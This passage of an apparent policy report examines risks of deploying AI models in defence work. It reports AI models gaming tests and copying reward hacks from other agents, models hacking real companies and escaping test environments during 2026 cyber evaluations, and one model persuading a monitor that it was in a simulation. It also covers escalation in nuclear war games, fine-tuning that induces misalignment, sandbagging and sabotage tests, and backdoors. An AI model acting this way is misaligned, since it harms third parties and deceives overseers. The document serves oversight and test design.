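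Measurement is weak across the field because researchers usually rely on another AI model to judge the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had different judges score the same answers under different counting rules, and the share rated as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and judges still rated 4.5% to 5.9% of its answers as misaligned. A rate of 6% in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model learned malicious behaviour from bad examples, though the rates of around 30% are much harder to dismiss.

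### What this implies for lawful military training

Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry trying to reduce excessive refusals could accidentally produce a model that deceives its users and sabotages systems, but they did not test this. Their training examples contained insecure code and reckless medical advice. Unlike lawful military work, these examples involved an assistant harming the person it was supposed to help.

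For 12 of their datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second version of each model on the same questions with good answers, and the misalignment almost disappeared. Specialising in a subject is therefore not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, presumably because the assistant was now providing the code for a legitimate purpose.

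This is fairly good news for a ministry that wants to fine-tune a model on supply records, equipment manuals or intelligence summaries. It also suggests a simple precaution for more sensitive subjects. A cyber unit's training examples could state who authorised an operation and why, instead of showing only a request for an attack followed by the code. Without that context, the only evidence of the assistant's motives is the attack itself.

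Military deception is a harder case. Suppose an army trains a model to write false radio messages that mislead an enemy about where the army's tanks are. The model could learn to deceive the enemy on its commander's orders, or it could learn that deceiving people is acceptable. Adding examples in which the model reports accurately on the operation to its own commander would make the first lesson more likely. In nine of the 13 datasets that Domingues and colleagues tested, deception increased more than any other behaviour, although it was already common before the training.

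Training a model on targeting has a similar problem, because the data is about violence. The medical results suggest that misalignment appears earlier and is harder to prevent when the training data is closely related to harm. But the medical examples were bad advice, while a lawful strike plan may be good advice about a violent subject. None of these experiments separated the effect of bad advice from the effect of a harmful subject.

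A ministry could test at modest cost whether training on lawful military tasks weakens a model's alignment. It could fine-tune one copy of the model on those tasks and another on civilian tasks of similar length and difficulty, then ask both the same questions, unrelated to either set of tasks. If the military copy gave no more harmful or dishonest answers than the civilian copy, that would be direct evidence that the lawful training is safe for that model. The ministry would have to repeat the comparison for each new model because models differ so much.

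### Which alignment training carries over

If adaptation can weaken good behaviour, a ministry might try to train the behaviour back in. Anthropic's work on the blackmail problem shows that this can easily appear to succeed. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which the AI declined to do something unethical. The scenarios closely resembled the test, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

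Kutasov and colleagues then kept similar scenarios but used answers in which the AI explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test did little to improve results in their broader audit, so a customer who saw only the original test would have thought the problem solved.

A different dataset worked better. In its conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice. The model had no tools and was in no danger of being shut down, so the conversations were very unlike the test. Yet about 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test did, and the model trained on them also did best in the broader audit.

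The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer for the dataset to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%, nearly as high as before any training.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behaved well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements from the documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little, although the model never needed the tools.

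For a defence ministry, this suggests that a list of forbidden requests is a poor way to teach a model restraint. Training it on cases in which an officer asks whether an order is lawful, with answers that explain the law and the relevant facts, might generalise better to orders the training did not cover. This is an extrapolation from civilian ethics, and lawyers would have to check the answers, because the model could also apply a wrong explanation to new orders.

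The results are also limited because Anthropic developed the training and most of the tests, and ran the experiments mainly on its smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues write that they can't rule out harmful actions in untested situations.

Seven months later, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both judgements can be right, since the May experiments identified the methods that worked best on particular tests, while Lindsey was describing alignment training in general. A ministry should start from the pessimistic view, because it has less experience of this training than Anthropic has and its models will meet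 situations that Anthropic's training did not cover.

### Fewer refusals, different values and lower reliability

When an adapted model behaves unexpectedly, people may call it misaligned without saying what has changed. It may refuse less often, favour different outcomes when it has a choice (which researchers call a change in values), or make more mistakes. Suppose an officer asks a model to go through 500 inspection reports and list the bridges that can carry a tank.

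| Change | What might happen | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | The model produces the list, where it used to decline | Count its answers to lawful requests and, separately, to unlawful ones |
| Different values | The model reads half the reports and hides this so that the work looks complete | Give it tasks where dishonesty would pay, and questions unrelated to its training |
| Lower reliability | The model reads every report but gets several weight limits wrong | Give it questions with known answers |

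These changes can happen separately. Domingues and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B refused slightly more often after fine-tuning, yet its bad behaviour increased. A ministry that counted only refusals would have thought the model had become slightly more cautious. Ministral-3-14B had the worst misalignment score but also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparently bad behaviour may have been error. Schreiber and Goldstein found 15 cases in which training on insecure code made a model either misaligned or less truthful, and only five in which it did both.

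EdgeRunner's edited model scored about 2% lower on general tests overall, much the same as on military ones. The general average hid a 13% drop on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. This loss of reliability is worrying in a model for intelligence analysts, who often have to judge whether a widely repeated claim is true. FitzGerald and colleagues did not test whether the edited model's values had changed.

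During security testing in 2026, testers ran Claude models without their cyber safeguards so that the models would carry out hacking exercises, and some of the models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Removing the safeguards deliberately changed what the models were allowed to do, but it did not give them the judgement to recognise a real company's network and stop. A military cyber unit needs a model that rarely refuses and has very good judgement of that kind, so the unit has to test for both.

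The remedies differ as well. A ministry can deal with lower reliability by checking the model's work or limiting it to easier tasks, and it can restore a few refusals with a filter outside the model. These measures do little to address a model that hides what it has done.

### A model built for defence from the start

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that removing refusals from a civilian model is only a stopgap. As they tried to remove more refusals, the model got worse at other tasks. Getting it to answer 93% of the veterans' questions led to an average loss of 14% on military tasks. They propose instead a military model that never goes through the safety training that causes the refusals. A government could build one without starting from nothing, by using a model that had learned from general text but had not yet been trained as an assistant.

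A purpose-built military model would arguably be better aligned with its deployer than a modified civilian one. A civilian model first learns to treat questions about weapons as suspicious, and then someone tries to undo that. A purpose-built model could learn from the beginning when violence is lawful, who may order it and when to question an order. It would have less to unlearn, and the deployer could decide in advance which behaviours to keep. FitzGerald and colleagues, for example, would keep protections against harassment and the exposure of personal information, and drop only those that obstruct a mission.

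Some civilian research supports teaching these principles early. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a specification, a written statement of how a model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents about different specifications. A ministry could base a specification on the law of armed conflict and its own chain of command. Later training on examples might then teach the model why soldiers may do some things that civilians may not.

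But early training may not protect a model from the effects of later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models whose pretraining data portrayed AI differently. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. A purpose-built model could have the same weakness, and armed forces would probably keep fine-tuning it as equipment and enemies changed. This result does not contradict Anthropic's finding that early improvements last, because Anthropic's later training rewarded good behaviour. Early improvements seem to survive further training of that kind, but not training that encourages bad behaviour.

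FitzGerald and colleagues' goal of "zero refusals" also needs a limit. Every question in their benchmark is legitimate, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. That model would also help an officer who asked how to hide the killing of prisoners. A model aligned with its deployer's policy should refuse that request whatever the officer's rank, because armed forces themselves forbid the act. The benchmark needs a matching set of unlawful requests, and pairs of requests in which one fact changes the answer. For instance, a model should help plan a strike on a barracks but object if the same building has become a hospital.

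No one has yet shown that a purpose-built model does better. All three military models in the benchmark are modified versions of civilian ones, and the company that recommends purpose-built models would profit from selling them. Frontier developers also rarely let outsiders work on their best models at such an early stage, so a ministry would need a developer's cooperation or have to start with a weaker model.

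A fair trial would adapt one early model in two ways. One version would get the usual civilian safety training and then military fine-tuning, while the other would get defence training throughout. Independent testers could compare the two versions' answers to lawful requests, refusals of unlawful ones, honesty on unrelated tasks and accuracy. They could then fine-tune both versions again on new military data and repeat the tests. The second round matters most, because the ministry would still have the problem it was trying to solve if a model were well aligned on delivery but not after its first update.

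## What happens when many capable models with brittle alignment are in use

A model can pass every test and still fail once in a very large number of actions. An armed force with thousands of copies of the model could see that failure every day, even though an office with one copy might never see it.

### How rare failures become frequent

When an AI agent costs far less than a clerk, staff give it tasks that nobody had time for before. They also give it more permissions, because an agent that has to ask before opening each file saves little time. The number of actions then grows much faster than the number of people who can check them, so each action gets less human attention.

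Suppose the agents in a military supply command take a million actions a day, such as changing an order or rerouting a lorry, and one action in 100,000 is a serious failure. An agent might, for example, send a field hospital's blood supplies to the wrong port and mark them as delivered. Although 99.999% reliable, the agents would cause ten serious failures a day, or 3,650 a year. A million actions a day is realistic for a large military. The Pentagon says its staff have already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, and 200,000 agents would reach that total with only five actions each per day.

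The number of undetected failures is the number of actions times the failure rate times the share of failures that reviewers miss. If a reviewer needs a minute for each action and works 400 minutes a day, the command would need 2,500 reviewers to check all one million daily actions. With 25 reviewers, it can check 1% of them. In ten days the agents would cause about 100 serious failures, and the reviewers would find about one, even if they caught every failure in the actions they checked.

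Better models will lower the failure rate, but use may grow faster. If the rate fell to a tenth while the number of actions rose twentyfold, the command would have 20 serious failures a day instead of 10.

Keeping humans in command is a common proposal, and it works well for a small number of large decisions, since a commander who approves three strikes a day can spend an hour on each. But a strike proposal may rest on hundreds of earlier steps in which agents chose, translated and ranked reports, and the commander sees only the result. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, also warn that people may come to rely on a model's advice and act on it with "minimal deliberation", which would leave the model in charge in practice. This risk is plausible, but their experiments did not test it because they involved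 no human decision-makers.

The command can make better use of its 25 reviewers by deciding in advance which actions matter most. If only 1,000 of the million daily actions could kill someone, the reviewers could spend ten minutes on each. The software would have to block those actions until a reviewer approved them, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask for approval.

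### Why copies of one model fail together

Ten failures a day is an average, and the failures may come in clusters. Copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. The copies also usually share instructions and databases, and receive updates at the same time. If a supplier switches from British to American dates, every agent may read 7 March as 3 July. The command could have no failures for 99 days and then 1,000 on the hundredth, too many for staff who can correct ten a day.

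Automatic checking is also less reliable when a model and its reviewer share weights. Suppose each gets one action in 100,000 seriously wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about once in 10 billion actions. If the reviewer is a copy that misreads the same document in the same way, both could be wrong nearly once in 100,000 actions, and the check would catch almost none of the mistakes.

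In a small real-world example, Anthropic found that four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in a hacking exercise had attacked the same real company, which had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

Copies of the same model don't always agree, though. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 9,514 questions about nuclear policy, five times each. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, and the models' outputs are also partly random.

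Copies of a model share tendencies more than exact answers. If a model has only a weak tendency toward one answer, staff who query several copies will see them disagree and know not to rely on any one answer. If all the copies share a blind spot, their agreement gives staff false confidence.

### Legal errors and models compressed for the field

On hard legal questions in combat, models fail far more often than once in 100,000 actions. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Each model recommended a course of action. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, and three AI models used them to judge whether each recommendation complied with the law of war.

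| Models | Legal compliance score |
|---|---|
| Commercial (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 85.0% to 92.0% |
| Large models with downloadable weights | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Small models for field hardware, at 16 bits per weight | 31.0% to 38.5% |
| The same small models at 8 bits | 19.0% to 27.0% |
| The same small models at 4 bits | 7.5% to 14.5% |

The last two rows show the effect of compression. A computer in a vehicle or a drone has little memory, so engineers may store each weight less precisely to make a model fit. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 cuts the memory that the weights need to about a quarter. It also changes the model's behaviour, and legal compliance fell more than tactical skill. The tactical score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell by about a fifth, from 0.19 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1, while its legal compliance fell by more than 60%. A ministry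 that tested a model at full size and then compressed it for the field would in effect be relying on test results for a different model.

However, the researchers compressed only the three small models, which performed too poorly to use even uncompressed. A larger model might lose much less from compression. Even at 4 bits, the small models took 17 to 20 seconds on average to reach a decision, over the researchers' five-second limit.

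Poor information was a problem for every model. With 40% of the sentences removed from each scenario, Claude Opus 4.6's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.74. With the same share of the information replaced by conflicting reports, it fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. An enemy could exploit this by planting false reports, and every copy of a model that read them might make the same mistake.

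These results support the objection that ordinary error matters more than misalignment. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because the model failed to identify that a legal rule applied, not because it identified the rule and broke it. Having models reason before answering raised compliance by an average of only 3.8 percentage points in the five models that could do it. Refusals were a poor guide to legal judgement. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict but none from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

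The objection is probably right about which failures are most common, and the cause of a failure does not affect the supply command's calculation. But misalignment can be harder to catch, because a model that pursues its task too narrowly may also explain away the evidence against what it is doing.

The researchers chose scenarios with legal dilemmas, so an 8% failure rate doesn't mean that a model breaks the law in 8% of ordinary staff work. The three AI judges were also among the nine models tested. On a sample of 27 scenarios, their verdicts matched those of human experts 85% to 93% of the time. That error is too large to rank the best three models, but too small to explain the gap between scores of 92% and 31%.

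### Simulated nuclear crises

Research on language models in war games began with much weaker models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had eight agents play invented countries for 14 simulated days, with a single model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, controlling all eight in each game. Every day the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models in the study escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

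A year later, Elbaum and Panter (2025) showed in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that simple changes could reduce escalation. They ran a similar game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%. They concluded that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security were premature.

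The results show that setup matters, but they come from ten runs of each version with a single model. The game also didn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that gave up without a fight would have scored well. When many copies of a model are in use, a low temperature makes them behave more alike, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

Newer models still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

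The models reached full-scale nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option, and one of the simulation's random accidents turned it into full-scale war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought the model was cautious, and brittle alignment makes that kind of mistake more likely. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

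Jensen and colleagues got very different numbers. Their eight models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers about escalation, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Their models answered a single multiple-choice question as advisers, while Payne's played many turns against an opponent and could lose. On average, Jensen's models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. A model has no single rate of choosing nuclear threats or strikes, so a ministry has to test each model in the role it will have.

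None of these simulations can show how a real command would behave. In a real command, a proposal goes through staff officers, lawyers and often allies, and leaders can phone the enemy, ask for more information or wait. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether the models are more aggressive than officers would be.

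Payne calls the games' scenarios deliberately artificial and notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of those decisions. Real commanders face restraints that the games lack, but also exhaustion and fear. The simulations are therefore better for finding which conditions, such as a deadline, change a model's advice than for predicting how likely war is.

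### Break-ins during tests in 2026

Stronger evidence comes from real computer networks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. The models had also used an internal message board to help each other without OpenAI's knowledge.

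OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting an unknown software flaw, while configuration errors caused the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes a report that the incidents at all four competing developers involved the same testing company, Irregular, which ran the Gemini test.

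Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and the company later found a fourth. In each, the company had wrongly told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

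The incidents also show why an average failure rate can mislead. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as serious. Seven runs had gone wrong, or about one in 69 million. However, six of those runs were among about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 23,500. When Anthropic rebuilt Mythos 5's exercise as a true simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A failure that is extremely rare overall can be common in one kind of situation, and a military cyber unit would put its models in that situation every day.

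Two cases help separate error from misalignment. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented most of the harm. But clearer evidence that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

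Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation would also have fooled one of Anthropic's new monitors, an AI system that reads a model's reasoning after the event. An ordinary error, such as a wrong figure in a stock list, doesn't come with an argument that persuades the checker to accept it. This difference is the best reason to worry about misalignment, even if ordinary errors are far more common.

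The conditions were unusual because testers had told the models to hack something and had removed their cyber safeguards. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch it. But correcting the configuration would not have prevented every case. Anthropic reported in August that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

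### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can pass bad behaviour on to each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. Honest agents could hand in working code that failed that test or report the fault. Agents cheated if they broke their instructions by writing code to produce the answer the faulty test expected.

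When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Even when a cheat was marked as rejected, the record showed agents a method that passed the test. This suggests that a military command should remove rejected work from agents' view rather than only mark it as rejected.

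Suppose a squadron's maintenance agents must record a sensor reading before an aircraft can fly. One agent can't get a reading from a broken sensor, so it enters a plausible number, and the system accepts it. If other agents can see that entry, they may start doing the same without any change to the model's weights, and the squadron may soon have several aircraft that appear to have passed inspection but have invented readings.

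The spread of cheating has limits. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but was only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of the agents in these networks cheated on their second problem. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% rate among agents that started with an empty record. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore be an easy precaution.

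The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after it saw an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of the models may depend on the setting, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show that cheating can spread quickly once it starts, but not how often it starts in real work.

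### Adversaries with the same capability

Cheap, plentiful AI also helps a country's enemies. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the example of searching for a faster way to factorise large numbers, which could break widely used encryption. A team of six mathematicians might spend a year and about a million dollars on one promising idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

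At about 30 cents an attempt, an AI's idea could be roughly three million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea and still be equally good value. This comparison holds only for problems where a computer can check an answer with little computation, such as factorising a number or finding a software flaw. On those problems, a country with enough computing power can tolerate failure in almost every attempt.

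Small groups also gain, because with AI they need fewer experts and less money. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues saw no sign that AI let individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival, but thought this might only reflect the technology of the time. They had no satisfactory answer to the spread of capability, since safeguards are brittle and no government can control which models foreign developers release. AI could also weaken deterrence, which depends on knowing whom to punish, by making cyber and biological attacks harder to trace.

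Events in 2026 support part of this. An attacker seeking money built a set of agents from an AI coding chatbot and written instructions, and compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents solved technical problems without an operator. SecurityBrief reports Google's finding that a China-linked espionage group tried to use Gemini to design an automated hacking tool. Criminals and spies stole passwords long before AI, so these cases are better evidence of faster attacks with fewer people than of a new kind of threat.

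The same abundance also strengthens defence. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google disrupts AI hackers exploiting unknown digital flaw* that OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT only to people who protect critical infrastructure, to help them find and repair flaws in their software. Defenders have some advantage because they have their own source code and can search it before they release a product. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the repair, so AI helps defence most in systems that are easy to update and least in the weapons that are hardest to replace. A cloud company can install a repair in hours, whereas even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. The US Navy formally began building the first of its new Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late this century.

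Generous and colleagues conclude that falling behind is itself dangerous, and that existing US defence plans can't preserve security on their own. They recommend closer partnerships with AI companies and a large computing centre for defence research at the national laboratories. Their employer would benefit from that spending, but the argument is persuasive, because an armed force that avoided failures of its own models by not using AI would still have to face an enemy's models.

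Not every agent needs broad permissions. Abundant AI gives the greatest advantage on tasks where answers are easy to check, and mistakes on these tasks also do the least harm. Ten thousand agents can search an air force's own software for flaws, and an engineer can confirm each flaw before anybody acts on it, so a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. If the same agents could attack foreign networks or redirect supplies without approval, staff would discover many of their mistakes only afterwards. An armed force can therefore expand the search for flaws as fast as its computers allow, while still being slow to let agents act on what they find.

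## Testing and monitoring models for defence use

A ministry cannot test every situation its agents will meet, so it has to decide how much evidence each use requires. An agent that summarises stock reports can go into service after light testing, while one that reroutes blood supplies needs much more.

### From requirements to retesting

Suppose a supply command wants an agent to keep its lorry depots stocked with spare parts. The usual sequence has six steps.

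| Step | Who runs it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The command, with its lawyers and testers | The agent must order the right part 99% of the time and never record a delivery that didn't happen |
| Developmental testing | The programme's technical testers | The agent works through thousands of old orders on an isolated copy of the depot's software |
| Operational testing | Ordinary users, with testers from outside the programme | Clerks at one depot use the agent for a month, but it can only draft orders |
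| Approval | A named official who accepts the risk | The agent may place orders of up to $500 at that depot |
| Monitoring | The deployer's staff | Clerks check a random sample of orders every day |
| Retesting | The same testers as before | The agent repeats the tests after any change to its model, instructions or tools |

In the United States, each service has a test agency that runs operational tests of major systems, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them. Frontier models can be tested less formally. The Pentagon and cloud companies tested Claude, for example, while Anthropic only responded to their feedback. However a model is tested, neither its supplier nor a manager whose budget depends on launching it should decide whether it has passed.

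The official approves a model only for a specific task. A model that orders lorry parts can also write software or discuss nuclear strategy, but its test results on ordering parts are very weak evidence of how well it does either.

Armed forces judge whether equipment is ready on a scale from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has worked in real operations). In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. An AI system could reach level 7 (a prototype in a realistic setting) and still fail when it encounters something unlike its training data.

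Browne and Bailey propose five gates for AI systems: alignment, test evidence, governance, data, and the readiness of the people who will use the system. A system must meet a minimum standard at each gate, so high accuracy can't make up for untrained operators. Browne and Bailey wrote about narrow systems, such as those used for target recognition. Their alignment gate would be harder to apply to a frontier model, which can behave in many more unintended ways.

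### Apollo Research's proposal

In October 2025, Pistillo and Stix proposed a set of alignment tests for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The tests look for scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developer or deployer didn't intend and hides this. The proposal lists eight kinds of behaviour, including sabotage, deliberate underperformance, lying, disabling oversight and secretly gaining access to restricted tools.

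Testers could look for deliberate underperformance by giving the model the same repair questions twice, adding a memo the second time that says high-scoring models will lose their access. A much lower second score would suggest that the model was underperforming on purpose. To test for lying, they could give the model a job it can't finish, ask what it did and compare the answer with the system's logs. To test for sabotage, they could ask it to repair a program that will replace it, then check whether the repair works.

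Pistillo and Stix compare these tests to a background check, which can turn up reasons to distrust someone but can't prove that they are trustworthy. They therefore also want tests of the safeguards around the model, in which people play a hostile model and try to get past the monitors, approval rules and shutdown controls. The results count only if the testers are at least as good at evasion as the model could be, and if the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test. The first condition is getting harder to meet. In 2026, one of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

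Both sets of tests would start in isolation. Agencies would then repeat them in realistic settings, starting with unclassified, low-stakes work such as automating documents. If a simpler, trusted model flagged something suspicious during this stage, testers could save the conversation and replay it thousands of times in isolation to see what the agent might have done next.

The agency would also decide before testing what results it would accept, how many tests to run and how much access the testers need. Otherwise, a manager with a deadline could find reasons to accept almost any result. Pistillo and Stix concede that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming, so the agency could only set limits that rule out clearly intolerable results. These limits would depend on the circumstances. A model that lies after testers give it a conflicting goal is less alarming than one that lies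 without prompting, and for combat uses the acceptable rate might be zero.

Finally, the Pentagon would write these limits into its prototype agreements as measures of success. A company whose model exceeded them would not get the follow-on production contract. This would give suppliers a financial reason to fix the problem, and the department would not have to wait for new rules.

The proposal has two weaknesses. OpenAI's model could enter operational use while its agreement was still a prototype deal, and once staff depend on a model, the Pentagon may need months to switch if it refuses the production contract. The threat of refusal therefore works best if the tests come before operational use.

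Suppliers may train their models to pass the tests, and Anthropic's experiments showed that training on near-copies of a test can do little to improve behaviour elsewhere. The Pentagon should tell suppliers which behaviours it will test but keep the exact questions secret. Apollo does this kind of testing and would probably gain business from the proposal, but that doesn't weaken the case for setting the limits in advance.

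### What Congress and the Pentagon have adopted

No Pentagon agreement with a frontier developer is publicly known to make production depend on tests like these. The redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract might contain a similar requirement. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum instead treated testing as a "blocker".

Congress has adopted part of the idea through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy and authorises spending for most of the Pentagon's activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to create a team to write a standard method for assessing AI models, with the level of assessment depending on the risk of each use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that Congress set no minimum performance level. The required contents they list include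 performance standards, testing procedures, ethical compliance and security, but not tests for deception.

The timetable is also slow. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess the department's major AI systems. If the leading model changes every month, as Michael says, it could change about two dozen times between the passage of the act and the second deadline.

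A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users in the department each year. A chatbot that helps 600 clerks book leave would need an assessment, but a targeting tool for 40 analysts might not. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A better rule would also cover any system that could contribute to someone's death.

Other sections of the act deal with related problems:

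- A steering committee of senior officials must write a policy for evaluating advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It has no staff or budget of its own, and by the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up.
- The Pentagon must write security standards for AI contractors that cover insiders, poisoned data and tampering. It must weigh the benefits against the cost of slowing AI down.
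- If the Pentagon waives its directive on autonomous weapons, it must tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days and give its reasons.

### How many clean tests are enough

Even a well-designed test can't rule out rare failures unless testers run it many times. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of failing seriously on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, testers can be 95% confident that *p* is below the value at which this chance is 5%. For small failure rates, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

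The last column of this table applies the rule to a command whose agents take a million actions a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Serious failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 tests without a failure. If the model fails once, they need about 470,000 tests in total.

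Even these numbers are optimistic, because real tests are rarely independent. If testers take 50 situations and reword each one 200 times, they have 10,000 tests but may learn little more than they would from the original 50. The tests also have to resemble the work the model will do. A cyber unit that relied on the rate of serious incidents across all of Anthropic's runs, instead of the far higher rate in hacking tests, would badly underestimate its risk.

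The rule does not help against a planted backdoor, because even 300,000 tests will not reveal the backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. The command needs other protection against sabotage, such as controls on training data and limits on what the agent can do.

### Models that recognise tests

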